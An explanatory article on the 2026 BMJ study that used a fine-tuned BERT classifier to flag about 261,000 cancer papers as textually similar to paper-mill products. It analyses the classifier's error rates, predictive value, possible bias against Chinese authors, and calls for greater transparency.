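# How publishers and research-integrity investigators responded to the 250,000 flagged cancer papers

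## What did the study flag, and what does a flag mean?

A paper mill is a business that produces fake or low-quality research manuscripts and sells authorship of them, usually to researchers who need publications to graduate or win promotion. Investigators have reported such businesses since the early 2010s, and they suspect cancer research is among the fields with the most paper-mill activity. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in the British medical journal *The BMJ* in January 2026, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues tried to measure how much of the cancer literature resembles what the mills produce. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products. (A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper.) The model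 flagged 261,245 of the 2,647,471 cancer papers they screened from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%.

A flag marks only a resemblance in wording. How seriously a publisher should take it depends on how the researchers built the classifier and how well it performed in testing.

### What paper mills sell, and why it leaves traces

Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, trace the term "paper mill" to the 1970s, when it meant firms that sold essays and theses to students. Today's mills sell a wider range of goods. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, by members of the anti-paper-mill initiative United2Act, describes how a mill may sell a whole manuscript to an existing team, or sell places on the author list one at a time, sometimes after a journal has accepted the paper. Some mills also handle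 the peer review, deal with comments after publication, or supply citations to their own products.

Paper mills do much of their business openly. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 of their advertisements, containing 51,812 dated prices. The advertisements came from seven businesses in seven countries, and a typical ghostwritten paper cost almost $800 (Times Higher Education, *Price of a scientific article?*, 2026). A place as first author ranged from $56 to $5,631 (Retraction Watch, *Buying a first author slot can cost you anywhere from $56 to $5,600*). The most expensive places generally came from a mill operating in Russia, while a mill in India offered every place for less than $150. These are asking prices, and buyers may have paid less.

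At such prices a mill needs volume, and the cheapest way to get it is to write a paper once and reissue it. Scancar and colleagues think mills work from templates made of stock sentences in which only the technical terms change. As a hypothetical example, a mill could take an abstract reporting that a certain microRNA (a short RNA molecule that regulates genes) speeds the growth of liver cancer cells, and make it about gastric cancer by changing two or three nouns. Each version may look unremarkable to the one editor who sees it, because the repetition shows only when someone compares many papers.

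There was already some evidence of this. Earlier researchers had found suspected mill papers with identical layouts and almost identical figure legends, and Bless and colleagues had found more repetition and a narrower vocabulary in retracted papers. Attempts to hide copying also leave traces. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* (Porter and McIntosh, 2024) describes software that searches for "tortured phrases", the odd rewordings of standard scientific terms that appear when somebody disguises plagiarised text.

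Scancar and colleagues started with cancer because pressure to publish is high, some of the common laboratory data are easy to fake, and there are too few specialists to review everything. They also suspected that paper mills produced a larger share of papers in molecular oncology than the 3% or so estimated earlier for biology and medicine generally. They used titles and abstracts because these are free to read, whereas full texts are often behind a paywall. They hypothesized that templates extend to these parts of a paper.

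### How the researchers built the classifier

In March 2025 the team downloaded more than 38 million records to screen from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They dropped papers whose abstracts were empty, truncated, unpunctuated, not in English or of unusual length, and kept only those from 1999 to 2024 that PubMed classes as journal articles. They also excluded reviews and clinical trials, which paper mills may produce too, but probably from different templates that would need a separate classifier. They then searched the remaining 17.4 million papers for terms such as "carcinoma", "leukaemia" and "tumour", which left 2,647,471 papers in 11,632 journals. The researchers concede that a few of these have little to do with cancer.

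The researchers took their examples of paper-mill work from the Retraction Watch Database, a public record of retractions and the reasons given for them. It held 64,457 entries in June 2025. Among the retractions that also appeared in PubMed, 5,657 were tagged "paper mill", and 2,270 of those belonged to the cancer collection. In 68 cases the retraction notice had replaced the original text, which left 2,202 papers for training and testing. Retraction Watch's staff assign the tag based on their reading of a publisher's notice, and publishers have no common standard for investigations, so the strength of the evidence can vary greatly between tagged papers.

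The classifier also needed examples of genuine papers, which were harder to find. Nobody keeps a list of them, and a random sample of the cancer literature would have included undetected paper-mill products. The team therefore picked 2,202 control papers, which they presumed genuine, from sources where they expected few fakes. A third came from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway, countries with no paper-mill retractions in the database. Another third came from four prestigious journals, *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*.

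Papers from Chinese institutions are very common among paper-mill retractions, so a classifier trained on them might simply learn to recognize the English of Chinese scientists. For the rest of the controls, the team therefore used 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan, which is mainly Mandarin-speaking and had only one paper-mill retraction in the cancer collection, and 101 papers by authors at Chinese institutions in the same four journals. They looked up every control on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on possible problems in published papers, and removed any with a reported concern. They still describe the controls as proxies for good research, not as verified genuine papers.

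The classifier is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a publicly available language model that is small by current standards. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on general text and training it further on examples of one task. The researchers compared BERT with five related models, some of them designed for biomedical text, and chose it because it did well and took little computing power to run.

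BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and some abstracts are longer. The team therefore split each title and abstract into sentences. In training, every sentence carried the label of the paper it came from, so that a perfectly ordinary sentence from a retracted paper counted as a paper-mill sentence. This makes the labels noisy, since honest authors write ordinary sentences too, but much of the noise comes out in the next step. When the classifier screens a new paper, it gives each sentence a probability of belonging to a paper-mill product, and the paper's score is the plain average:

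score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of sentences, counting the title, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If three of an abstract's ten sentences score 0.9 and the other seven score 0.2, the average is 0.41, far below that of an abstract whose sentences are all formulaic. One stock phrase therefore adds little to the score of an otherwise distinctive paper. The team also tried a more complex method that accounted for sentence order, but it did no better than the average.

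The classifier flags a paper when its score passes a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that flags fewer genuine papers (higher specificity), even though it also misses more paper-mill papers (lower sensitivity).

### How well it did in testing

Of the 4,404 labelled papers, the team used 3,082 for training and 771 for adjusting the settings, and held back 551 for an internal test. For an external test, they used papers that integrity investigators, often called sleuths, had listed after finding evidence of image manipulation. After removing papers that were also in the Retraction Watch set, the team had 3,094 suspected mill papers. They added 3,100 new controls from the Nordic countries and the four journals.

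| Test | Paper-mill papers flagged (sensitivity) | Control papers left unflagged (specificity) | All papers sorted correctly (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (Retraction Watch) | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) | 502 of 551 (91%) |
| External (investigators' lists) | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) | 5,771 of 6,194 (93%) |

The external test is the more persuasive of the two because the classifier used text to flag 87% of the papers that investigators had listed after examining images. However, researchers can manipulate images without help from a mill, so some of those 3,094 papers may be mislabeled. The 99% specificity also comes from Nordic papers and papers in elite journals, which are not a fair sample of honest cancer papers in the wider literature.

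The team also checked 873 cancer papers that earlier studies had reported for errors in their materials. Some named cell lines that were misidentified or impossible to verify. Others gave the wrong nucleotide sequence for a reagent, so the short stretch of DNA or RNA described would not have targeted the stated gene. The classifier had no information about these errors, and it flagged 630 of the papers, or 72%. This suggests that formulaic wording and faulty content tend to go together, but the figure is not a measure of sensitivity, since honest laboratories make such mistakes too. The classifier flags many laboratory gene studies anyway, so the result would be easier to interpret alongside a matched group of gene studies without errors.

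News coverage of these tests mostly cites the figure of 91%, and often misinterprets it. A press release from the Queensland University of Technology, where the study's co-author Adrian Barnett works, said that the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time" (QUT, 2026). Lacsina, in the Gulf News article *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, took this to mean that the tool had caught about 91% of known paper-mill papers. But 91% is the overall accuracy in the internal test, which counts genuine papers correctly left unflagged as well as fakes correctly flagged. The classifier caught 87% of the paper-mill papers, missing 37 of 276 in the internal test and 396 of 3,094 in the external one.

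The chance that a flagged paper came from a mill, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common mill papers are among the papers screened. Neither percentage gives that chance. Both test sets were designed to be about half mill papers, a larger share than anyone believes exists in the cancer literature.

### Where the flags fell

Scancar and colleagues report that 9.87% of the papers were flagged overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.83% to 9.90%. The interval is narrow because the collection is large. It accounts for chance variation in which papers the collection contains, but not for the classifier's errors, so it is of almost no use for judging how closely the share of flagged papers matches the share of real paper-mill products.

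The classifier flagged around 1% of each year's papers in the early 2000s. The number of flagged papers then grew roughly exponentially until 2022, and by the early 2020s the classifier was flagging more than 15% of a year's papers (26,457 of 171,656). QUT gave a slightly higher peak, "over 16 per cent in 2022", and many news reports repeat that figure instead of the one in the BMJ paper.

Some of this rise may come from the training data. Most of the retracted papers used in training appeared between 2013 and 2023, so the classifier may miss older templates, and the low figures before 2010 do not show that mills were absent. After 2022 the count falls slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers and researchers may have begun to curb the mills, that the mills may have moved to new templates with the arrival of generative AI, or that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent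 papers. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, so the fall may not mean that mills are producing fewer papers.

The classifier flagged the highest share of papers in gastric cancer, at 22% (18,398 of 82,690), followed by bone cancer at 21% (8,458 of 39,433) and liver cancer at 20% (26,730 of 136,719). Lung cancer had the largest number of flagged papers, 28,435. Most types fell between 10% and 15%, and breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers had the lowest shares. Gastric and liver cancer are common in China, which may explain part of their share, since Chinese institutions publish so many of the flagged papers. The team also point out that gastric cancer accounts for 25% of all misidentified cell lines and liver cancer for 15%. That would fit with paper mills exploiting popular topics or repeatedly adapting the same early templates.

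The share of flagged papers varied at least as much by kind of research as by kind of cancer. It was above 10% in fundamental cancer biology, treatment development, and diagnosis and prognosis, but below 2% in epidemiology, health policy and supportive care. A plausible reason is that laboratory studies of one gene in one cell line follow a fixed pattern and need no patients, which makes them easy to invent. But that pattern can also make honest laboratory papers sound alike, so the higher share could reflect both paper mills and, to some degree, a classifier that reacts to formulaic writing.

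The researchers sorted papers by the country of the first author's institution. The classifier flagged 177,907 of China's 497,672 papers (36%), about two thirds of all the flags in the study. Iran had the next highest rate at 20% (6,801 of 33,935), followed by Saudi Arabia at 16% and Egypt at 15%. The United States had the second-largest number of flagged papers, 10,511, but these were only 2% of its cancer research. An author's address shows where a possible customer works but gives little indication of where the mill is. Anna Abalkina, who helped compile the price data, found that a single Russian mill had sold publications to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries. It is disputed how far the Chinese figure reflects stylistic habits rather than fraud.

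Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor (a journal's average number of recent citations per paper), the share of flagged papers rose from a low level in the early 2000s to over 10% in 2022 (3,383 of 28,991 papers). Most of the major publishers also had large numbers of flagged papers. A journal's prestige therefore offers less protection against paper-mill work than editors and readers might hope, even if a fair proportion of these flags are mistaken.

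### What a flag means

Scancar and colleagues define flagged papers as articles whose titles and abstracts are textually similar to retracted papers with the "paper mill" tag. They add that flagging is "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct." This caveat matters because papers can be flagged for different reasons. A flagged paper may come from a mill or involve some other kind of misconduct. It may also be honest work that a mill copied, or honest work modeled on a published mill paper. Or the classifier may have made a mistake.

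The score does not show which of these is true. Editors cannot see which features of a sentence raised the probability given by a model like BERT, so they cannot point to a phrase and ask the authors to explain it. To find out which is true, somebody has to examine the paper's images, reagents, data and authorship. The three journals piloting the classifier on new manuscripts leave every decision to people.

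Outsiders cannot easily check the flags either. The team have kept the model and its code private so that mills cannot use them to test their own manuscripts, which is a sound reason. They have not published the list of flagged papers either, although Barnett will supply it on reasonable request. As a result, an author may never learn that their paper was flagged, and a publisher has to ask for the list before it can check its own titles.

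Many accounts of the study confused a flag with a finding of misconduct. A trade journal for doctors ran the news under the headline *10% of Cancer Research May be Fake*. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, said the team had examined whether language patterns alone could reveal misconduct. A commentary on a cancer news site, OncLive's *Concerns Escalate About the Fundamental Integrity of Scientific Peer-Reviewed Literature* (2025), described a growing percentage of manuscripts "identified as fraudulent", then conceded in the next paragraph that the model does not prove the accusation. Lagidze (2026), in *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research papers…*, calls the training papers "confirmed" paper-mill papers, though the researchers only assumed that the labels were right. Lacsina, who misread the 91%, did tell readers plainly that a flag is not evidence of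 misconduct.

### From preprint to second wave

Scancar and his co-authors posted the study on bioRxiv on 3 September 2025 as a preprint, a version released before peer review, titled *Revealing the paper mill iceberg*. Three days later, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) linked to the finding, summarised as a model that "flags almost 10 percent of cancer research literature as being paper mill papers". *Nature* also covered the preprint in 2025. By the end of October, OncLive was quoting a flagged share of 9.87%, the same figure as in the final paper.

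*The BMJ* published the peer-reviewed version on 29 January 2026. QUT issued its press release the next day, and a first round of general news coverage followed. A second round came in July 2026, when several outlets presented the study as new. Lacsina, writing on 16 July, gave no publication date and wrote that the study "lands as publishers face mounting pressure". A *Nature* report earlier that month on citations to suspected paper-mill papers, which Lacsina mentions, may have prompted the article. Lagidze followed on 5 August and noted that the study had come out earlier in the year. All this coverage rests on the same 261,245 flags. Publishers could have known the headline figure since September 2025, almost five months before the BMJ paper appeared.

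## How many of the flagged papers are likely to be genuine?

Scancar and colleagues estimate that around 30% of the flags are mistaken, if one cancer paper in ten comes from a paper mill. But their test results are compatible with anywhere from about 21,000 to about 108,000 genuine papers among the 261,245 flagged. The number could be higher still if the classifier flags honest Chinese papers more often than it flagged the control papers in its tests. Nearly all the uncertainty arises because nobody has measured what share of ordinary honest cancer papers the classifier flags.

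"Genuine" here means only that a paper did not come from a mill, so it may still involve other misconduct.

### From test results to predictive value

The positive predictive value combines the classifier's sensitivity (mill papers flagged) and specificity (genuine papers left alone) with the prevalence of mill papers, meaning their share of everything screened:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

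The numerator is the share of all papers that come from paper mills and are flagged. The denominator adds the share that are genuine but flagged. The term 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate, the share of genuine papers that the classifier flags.

In the internal test, the classifier flagged 86.6% of mill papers and 4.4% of controls. If 1,000 out of 10,000 cancer papers came from mills, it would flag 866 of them at those rates, along with 393 of the 9,000 genuine papers. Of the 1,259 flagged papers, 69% would come from mills, which agrees with the figure of about 0.7 that Scancar and colleagues give.

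If only 300 of the 10,000 papers came from mills, the same classifier would flag 260 of them, along with 423 of the 9,700 genuine papers, and only 38% of its flags would be correct. Its error rates are the same as before, but the percentage is lower because the pool contains fewer fake papers and more genuine ones that could be flagged by mistake.

The predictive value is higher in the external test because the classifier flagged only 0.9% of the controls. It is 92% at a prevalence of 10%, and 76% at 3%.

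The 3% figure is an existing estimate for biology and medicine as a whole. Adam Day, director of Clear Skies, a London company that develops tools to spot fake papers, put the share close to 3% for 2022, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. He added that it might be much larger in some subfields, such as cancer. The 10% figure is an assumption by Scancar and colleagues, who argue that prevalence is probably higher in cancer research than elsewhere but concede that the true value is unknown. Reports from journals don't narrow it down much, since estimates of paper mills' share of submitted manuscripts range from 2% to 46%.

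The team also compare their 9.87% with the earlier 3%, but warn that the two estimates used different data, periods and criteria. The 9.87% is also the share of papers flagged, whereas the 3% is an estimate of the share that came from mills. At the internal error rates, if exactly 3% of papers came from mills, 6.8% would still be flagged.

### Working backwards from the flag rate

Instead of assuming a prevalence, one can infer it from the share of papers that the classifier flagged. That share has two parts, the mill papers it caught and the genuine papers it flagged by mistake:

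flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the internal figures, the numerator is 0.0987 + 0.9564 − 1 = 0.0551 and the denominator is 0.8659 + 0.9564 − 1 = 0.8223, so the prevalence is about 6.7%. With the external figures, it is 10.4%.

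| Test figures used | False-positive rate | Implied share of cancer papers from mills | Share of flags that are right | Genuine papers among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 4.4% (12 of 275) | 6.7% | 59% | about 108,000 |
| External | 0.9% (27 of 3,100) | 10.4% | 92% | about 21,000 |

The correction also reveals a problem with the predictive value of 0.7. If 10% of cancer papers came from mills and the internal error rates held, the classifier should have flagged 12.6% of the collection, but it flagged only 9.87%. When the internal figures are used consistently, the predictive value falls to 59%. A prevalence of 3% fits the flag rate only if the classifier flags about 7.5% of genuine papers, in which case only 26% of the flags are correct.

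The internal test can't rule out a false-positive rate of 7.5%. It wrongly flagged 12 of 275 controls, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 7.5%. Scancar and colleagues did not calculate intervals for their test results because, they said, they used fixed validation sets. As the false-positive rate rises across this interval, the predictive value falls from 77% to 27%. Chance in one small control group is therefore enough to change the estimate from most flags being right to most being wrong, even if the controls were suitable.

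Sensitivity matters much less than the false-positive rate. The tests may overstate sensitivity because they used mill papers that had already been caught, and the classifier may miss better disguised ones more often. If the true sensitivity is 60%, the implied prevalence rises from 6.7% to 9.9%, but the share of flags that are right barely changes, from 59% to 60%. This is because the number of mistaken flags is the number of genuine papers multiplied by the false-positive rate, and most papers are genuine on either estimate. By contrast, if the false-positive rate across the cancer literature is 5.2%, half the flags are wrong.

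### Why the choice of controls matters so much

Both false-positive rates come from papers the team picked because they were unlikely to be fake, mostly Nordic papers and papers in four elite journals. That was a reasonable way to keep undetected fakes out of the training data, but a poor way to learn how the classifier treats a genuine but unremarkable paper from a provincial hospital in China or Poland.

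The controls could be too easy to distinguish from mill papers simply because they come from prestigious journals. A paper in *Cell* usually reports a long series of experiments on a new mechanism. A typical mill paper reports that one molecule affects the growth of one kind of cancer cell, as do many honest papers in modest journals. A classifier that learned to separate outstanding work from routine work would do well in both tests and then flag routine work across the literature. Scancar and colleagues accept that their choice of controls is "open to criticism", although they stress a different drawback, that the classifier may miss subtler fakes.

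On the other hand, if some of the 12 flagged control papers were undetected mill products, the classifier was right about them and its true false-positive rate is lower than 4.4%.

The flag rates in the wider collection provide an independent check on the false-positive rate, which can't be higher than the overall flag rate in any group of papers (as long as the classifier flags mill papers at a higher rate than genuine ones). The classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s and 2% of American papers. Of the 2,149,799 papers that didn't come from Chinese institutions, it flagged 83,338, or 3.9%. A false-positive rate of 4.4% would have produced about 94,000 flags in that last group even if it contained no mill papers.

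The internal false-positive rate therefore cannot apply everywhere. The true rate must average below 4% outside China, and it is no higher than about 2% for American papers. If the rate is much higher anywhere, it is most likely among Chinese papers, which account for two thirds of the flags.

The gap between the two tests fits this suspicion. At the external rate, there should have been two or three false positives among the 275 internal controls, but there were 12. The main known difference between the control groups is that nearly a third of the internal controls came from Taiwan and China. That would be roughly 88 papers, if the random split kept the proportions of the full control set. If the other 187 had the same false-positive rate as the external controls, they account for fewer than two of the 12. That leaves about ten false positives among the Taiwanese and Chinese papers, a rate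 of about 12%.

This is a rough estimate from a handful of papers, and the real figure could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 20%. The Taiwanese controls may also have included more routine laboratory work than the Nordic ones, in which case subject matter rather than language would explain the difference. But these were among Taiwan's most cited cancer papers, and ordinary papers would probably fare worse.

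Scancar and colleagues pooled the errors from both tests, reasoning that they had similar characteristics, and found 39 false positives among 3,375 controls, which they considered too few to show a pattern. However, the pooled rate of 1.2% comes almost entirely from the external controls, which outnumber the internal ones by more than eleven to one. Pooling therefore hides the contrast between internal and external controls, the only one that bears on bias.

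### The letters to *The BMJ*

In letters to *The BMJ* in April and May 2026, critics objected that the paper-mill papers used to train the classifier were mostly Chinese, while the control papers came from other countries and more prestigious journals. They argued that the classifier may therefore penalise authors who are not native English speakers, and that outsiders cannot check this because the team has kept the model private.

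The team anticipated the first objection and added Taiwanese and Chinese controls, but they still list it as a residual bias. Because so few of the controls are Chinese papers, the classifier could still be using phrases common among Chinese scientists to tell the two groups apart, even if those phrases have nothing to do with fraud.

The classifier rarely flags Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian scientists, who also mostly write in a second language, and this weakens the general complaint about non-native English. A narrower worry remains about the English of scientists in China and perhaps a few other countries. High flag rates in other countries, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia, don't settle the question, because they could equally reflect second-language English or demand for bought papers.

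The classifier's 91% accuracy does not mean that it flags 9% of genuine papers, because 37 of its 49 mistakes in the internal test were mill papers that it missed. If it did, roughly nine in ten flags across the collection would be wrong. Scancar and colleagues did estimate the predictive value, and told readers that about 30% of flags would be false positives, although the estimate needs the corrections described above.

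No reply from the team to the letters had come to light by 5 December 2026. Their main defence is in the paper itself.

### Does the team's defence hold?

Of the 433 mill papers that the classifier missed across both tests, 90% had a first author at a Chinese institution, compared with 47% of the validation papers overall. Scancar and colleagues argue that a classifier that only picked out Chinese writing would rarely miss a Chinese mill paper, so they consider the worry about Chinese writing style "somewhat ameliorated".

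The 47% is the wrong figure for comparison because it covers all 6,745 papers in the two tests, of which 3,370 were mill papers and 3,375 were controls. Only mill papers can be missed, so the comparison should be with the Chinese share of the mill papers alone. About 3,170 of the 6,745 papers were Chinese. Few of these can be controls, since Chinese papers made up only 5% of the internal controls, and the external controls came from Nordic institutions and the four elite journals. If nearly all the Chinese papers were mill papers, the mill group was about 94% Chinese. Even if 100 were controls, the share would be 91%.

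The 90% Chinese share among the missed papers is then about what one would expect if the classifier missed Chinese and other mill papers equally often. With the higher estimate, it missed about 12% of the Chinese mill papers and about 21% of the others, which is the reverse of what the defence requires. The exact numbers depend on how many of the external controls were Chinese papers, but for any likely number, the difference between 90% and 47% is mostly due to the make-up of the validation set. If gastric, liver, lung and colorectal cancer are less common topics among the controls, the same problem affects the team's finding that they were overrepresented among the missed papers.

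The classifier's high scores in the two tests do not show that it can tell a Chinese mill paper from an honest Chinese paper. On these estimates, a rule that flagged every paper from a Chinese institution and no others would have caught more than 90% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged very few controls, which is at least as good as the classifier.

The classifier left 64% of Chinese cancer papers unflagged, so it must be using something in the text other than signs of Chinese authorship. But it could respond to templates and also be biased against Chinese authors, and the flag rate alone does not separate the two effects.

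The other half of the defence is that false positives were rare and that no country had an excess of them. The controls included too few ordinary Chinese papers for this to be reassuring. The internal test probably had about 13 Chinese controls, all from elite journals. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, the true false-positive rate for such papers could still be 20%.

Scancar and colleagues also cite indirect evidence. Flagged papers increased while paper mills were known to be growing, and they cluster in laboratory research, where earlier work has found many suspect papers. They are also common at publishers with a record of problems, including some that the Chinese government has listed as "in conflict with academic rigour". All of this is consistent with a classifier that detects paper mills, but most of it is also consistent with one that reacts to routine Chinese laboratory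 papers, because Chinese research output grew over the same years and many of those papers appeared in the same journals.

How much does the bias question matter for the total? The classifier flagged 177,907 of 497,672 Chinese papers. With a sensitivity of 87%, different false-positive rates among honest Chinese papers would give these results:

| Honest Chinese papers flagged by mistake | Implied share of Chinese cancer papers from mills | Genuine papers among the Chinese flags |
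|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (the internal rate) | 38% | about 13,000 (8%) |
| 12% (the rough inference above) | 32% | about 41,000 (23%) |
| 20% | 24% | about 76,000 (43%) |
| 30% | 10% | about 134,000 (75%) |

For papers from outside China, the external error rate of 0.9% implies that about 18,000 of the 83,338 flags are mistaken. Adding these to the 12% row gives about 59,000 genuine papers, or 23% of all flags. With 20%, the total is about 94,000, or 36%. These estimates are better guides than one based on a single worldwide error rate, though the 12% is uncertain and the external rate is probably too low for routine papers outside China.

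The table also shows that it is hard to attribute all the Chinese flags to error. If mills produced only 3% of Chinese cancer papers, the classifier would have to be wrongly flagging about a third of the honest ones. The published tests don't rule that out, but it would be a very high error rate for a classifier that flags so few papers from most other places.

Even if the classifier is unbiased, a flag is more likely to be wrong in a country where flags are rare. At the external false-positive rate, the classifier would flag almost 1% of honest American papers. It flagged only 2% of American papers in all, so roughly half of those flags would be mistakes.

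### Adam Day's objection and Barnett's answer

Day raised the problem of false positives again in July 2026, when Barnett's group applied the classifier to 33,159 papers in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals and flagged 4,085. He said that earlier research had found that BERT, the language model underlying the classifier, misclassified genuine papers as fake, and that it was unclear whether this had affected the new results. *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026), a news article in *China Science Daily*, reported both this criticism and Barnett's reply. Barnett accepted that some of the 4,085 might be genuine, but said this would not change the overall pattern because the sample was so large.

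Day's company sells tools that do a similar job, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison. His objection is still sound, though BERT has no single false-positive rate. The rate depends on the examples a particular version was trained on, the threshold used and the papers screened. Applying the two rates from the BMJ tests gives an estimate of between 250 and 1,300 genuine papers among the 4,085.

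Whether Barnett is right depends on which genuine papers the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose that mill papers average 20 citations, genuine papers average 10, and 30% of the flagged group are genuine papers flagged at random. The flagged group then averages 17 citations. Errors of this kind make the measured difference smaller than the true one but don't create it, and it can still be detected in a large sample, so Barnett's answer is a good one in this case.

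A large sample does not correct systematic errors. If the classifier tends to flag honest papers on fashionable molecules, and other scientists cite papers on those molecules more often, then the flagged group will have extra citations even if mills had no part in them. Adding more papers would only measure that misleading difference more precisely. Likewise, in the BMJ study's comparison of countries, screening half a million Chinese papers instead of five thousand would not correct a classifier that was biased against Chinese authors.

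### What test would answer the charge of bias?

Nobody has measured the false-positive rate among ordinary honest papers by authors at Chinese institutions. Scancar and colleagues suggest that future researchers verify a larger and more diverse set of Chinese papers by hand. If the true rate is near 12%, about 450 verified papers would measure it to within three percentage points. The papers would need to come from the middling journals where most Chinese cancer research appears, and to cover the same years, cancers and laboratory methods as the flagged papers. Checking them would be slow, because someone would have to see the original data and establish that the named authors did the work.

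Outsiders could measure the false-positive rate without the model. They would need the list of flagged papers from Barnett and a set of verified cancer papers from the collection, and could then count how many of the verified papers were flagged. The objection in the letters is correct that this falls short of full independent testing, because nobody outside the team can score a new or altered text.

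Investigators could use a blind comparison to test the flags without having to prove that any paper is genuine. They would pair flagged and unflagged Chinese papers on the same subject, from the same year and similar journals, then check the images, cell lines and reagents without knowing which papers were flagged. If serious problems were equally common in both groups, the classifier would be detecting little more than writing style. If they were much more common in the flagged papers, it would be hard to argue that the classifier was only picking up English typical of Chinese researchers. The comparison would still miss fakes whose images and reagents look clean.

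The team could test the language question by asking professional editors to rewrite abstracts from verified Chinese papers in more idiomatic English, without changing the science, and then scoring both versions. If the scores fell sharply after editing, that would mean the classifier was responding to the prose.

The easiest check is to look at the flag rate for Chinese papers year by year, which requires no new papers. Most Chinese cancer papers from the early 2000s predate the first reports of paper mills and are probably genuine, so the flag rate for those years sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. A limit of 2% or 3% would be strong evidence that the classifier does not flag papers just for their Chinese English. It would not rule out false positives caused by newer topics, such as microRNAs, that honest Chinese laboratories took up later.

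## What have research-integrity specialists asked for?

Specialists who study paper mills have mostly asked for more information to be made public, including journals' retraction rates and the content of peer reviews. Scancar and colleagues have kept their own list of flagged papers private, along with the model that produced it. They have good reasons, but the secrecy has drawbacks for readers and for researchers whose papers were flagged.

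### The editorial in *The BMJ*

Cristina Candal-Pedreira and Alberto Ruano-Ravina wrote The BMJ's editorial on the study, *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (26 March 2026). They knew the training data well because they had used the Retraction Watch Database for an earlier study, *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal-Pedreira, Ross and colleagues, 2022).

Research-integrity specialists give four reasons why these papers are hard to detect. The papers are scattered across many journals, and people usually examine them one at a time. Checking after publication depends on fairly few specialist sleuths. Some journals have little incentive to admit that they have published fakes on a large scale, and editors have reportedly been involved. Many researchers also don't know about the problem.

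A classifier that screens 2.6 million abstracts addresses the scattering well, but it does little about the shortage of sleuths. If checking one flagged paper took two hours, checking all 261,245 would take nearly 300 people a year of full-time work.

Screening software can do even less about corrupt editors, who will ignore its warnings. Richardson (2025), who also helped compile the mills' price data, found that papers with shared images tend to come out at around the same time and in the same journal. He thinks mills place them in batches, probably with editors' knowing cooperation. Bishop (2026) describes in *Paper Mills* how an organisation based in China offered the scientist Csaba Szabo money to help get articles published. Szabo pretended to be interested so he could learn how the organisation worked, and could have made thousands of dollars.

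Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina call the study "a timely and necessary contribution", but they say only that large-scale detection "might be feasible" with such methods. Their comments appear in extracts that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) circulated to members of a global health-information network.

### Retraction rates and researcher profiles

The editorial also proposes that journals' retraction counts and rates appear beside their impact factors. Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina hope this would give journals better incentives, but it could do the opposite, because a retraction rate leaves out bad papers that a journal published but never retracted. Suppose one journal publishes 1,000 papers, 100 of them from mills, and retracts none. Another publishes 1,000 papers, 20 of them from mills, and retracts all 20. The second journal was more careful, but its retraction rate would be 2%, while the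 first journal's would be 0%.

Readers also can't learn much about most journals from retractions, which are too rare. *Retraction data are still useless*, a January 2026 blog post from the University of Regensburg, puts them at about 0.02% to 0.04% of all articles, though the yearly rate has risen to around 0.2%. Even in the cancer collection, the 2,270 paper-mill retractions are less than 0.1% of the papers. It would be fairer to show the retraction rate together with the number of concerns readers have reported and how long the journal took to resolve them.

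The second proposal is to mark retractions and expressions of concern in researchers' public profiles, such as those on ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. (An expression of concern is a journal's notice that a paper is in doubt.) This seems more promising, since people buy papers to advance their careers, and exposure currently seems to do those careers little harm. In *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, McIntosh (2026) tracked 278 authors from an authorship-for-sale network that became public in 2022. More than 90% of them kept publishing, and 23% had links to a grant.

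A mark in a profile would alert the next employer or funder to a retraction. It should include the reason, because journals also retract papers for honest mistakes. It would not cover the many suspect papers that no journal has acted on, so McIntosh also asks funders to look at patterns of co-authorship.

Three weeks before the cancer study came out, Bishop wrote that journals should publish peer reviews, even if the reviewers stay anonymous, so that readers can see whether anyone seriously examined a paper. She also co-wrote *'Stamp out paper mills'* (2025), a *Nature* article on how to fight fake research. The nine other investigators included Byrne, a co-author of the cancer study, and Adam Day, who later criticised the classifier's false positives.

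### The case for releasing the list and the model

Scancar and colleagues do not say what would count as a "reasonable request" for the list of flagged papers.

One argument for publishing it is that other researchers could test the flags without asking permission from the people who produced them. This matters particularly because of the letters alleging bias against Chinese authors. Barnett himself, writing with Matt Spick in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (2026), encourages all researchers to release their analytical code, partly to show that they did the work.

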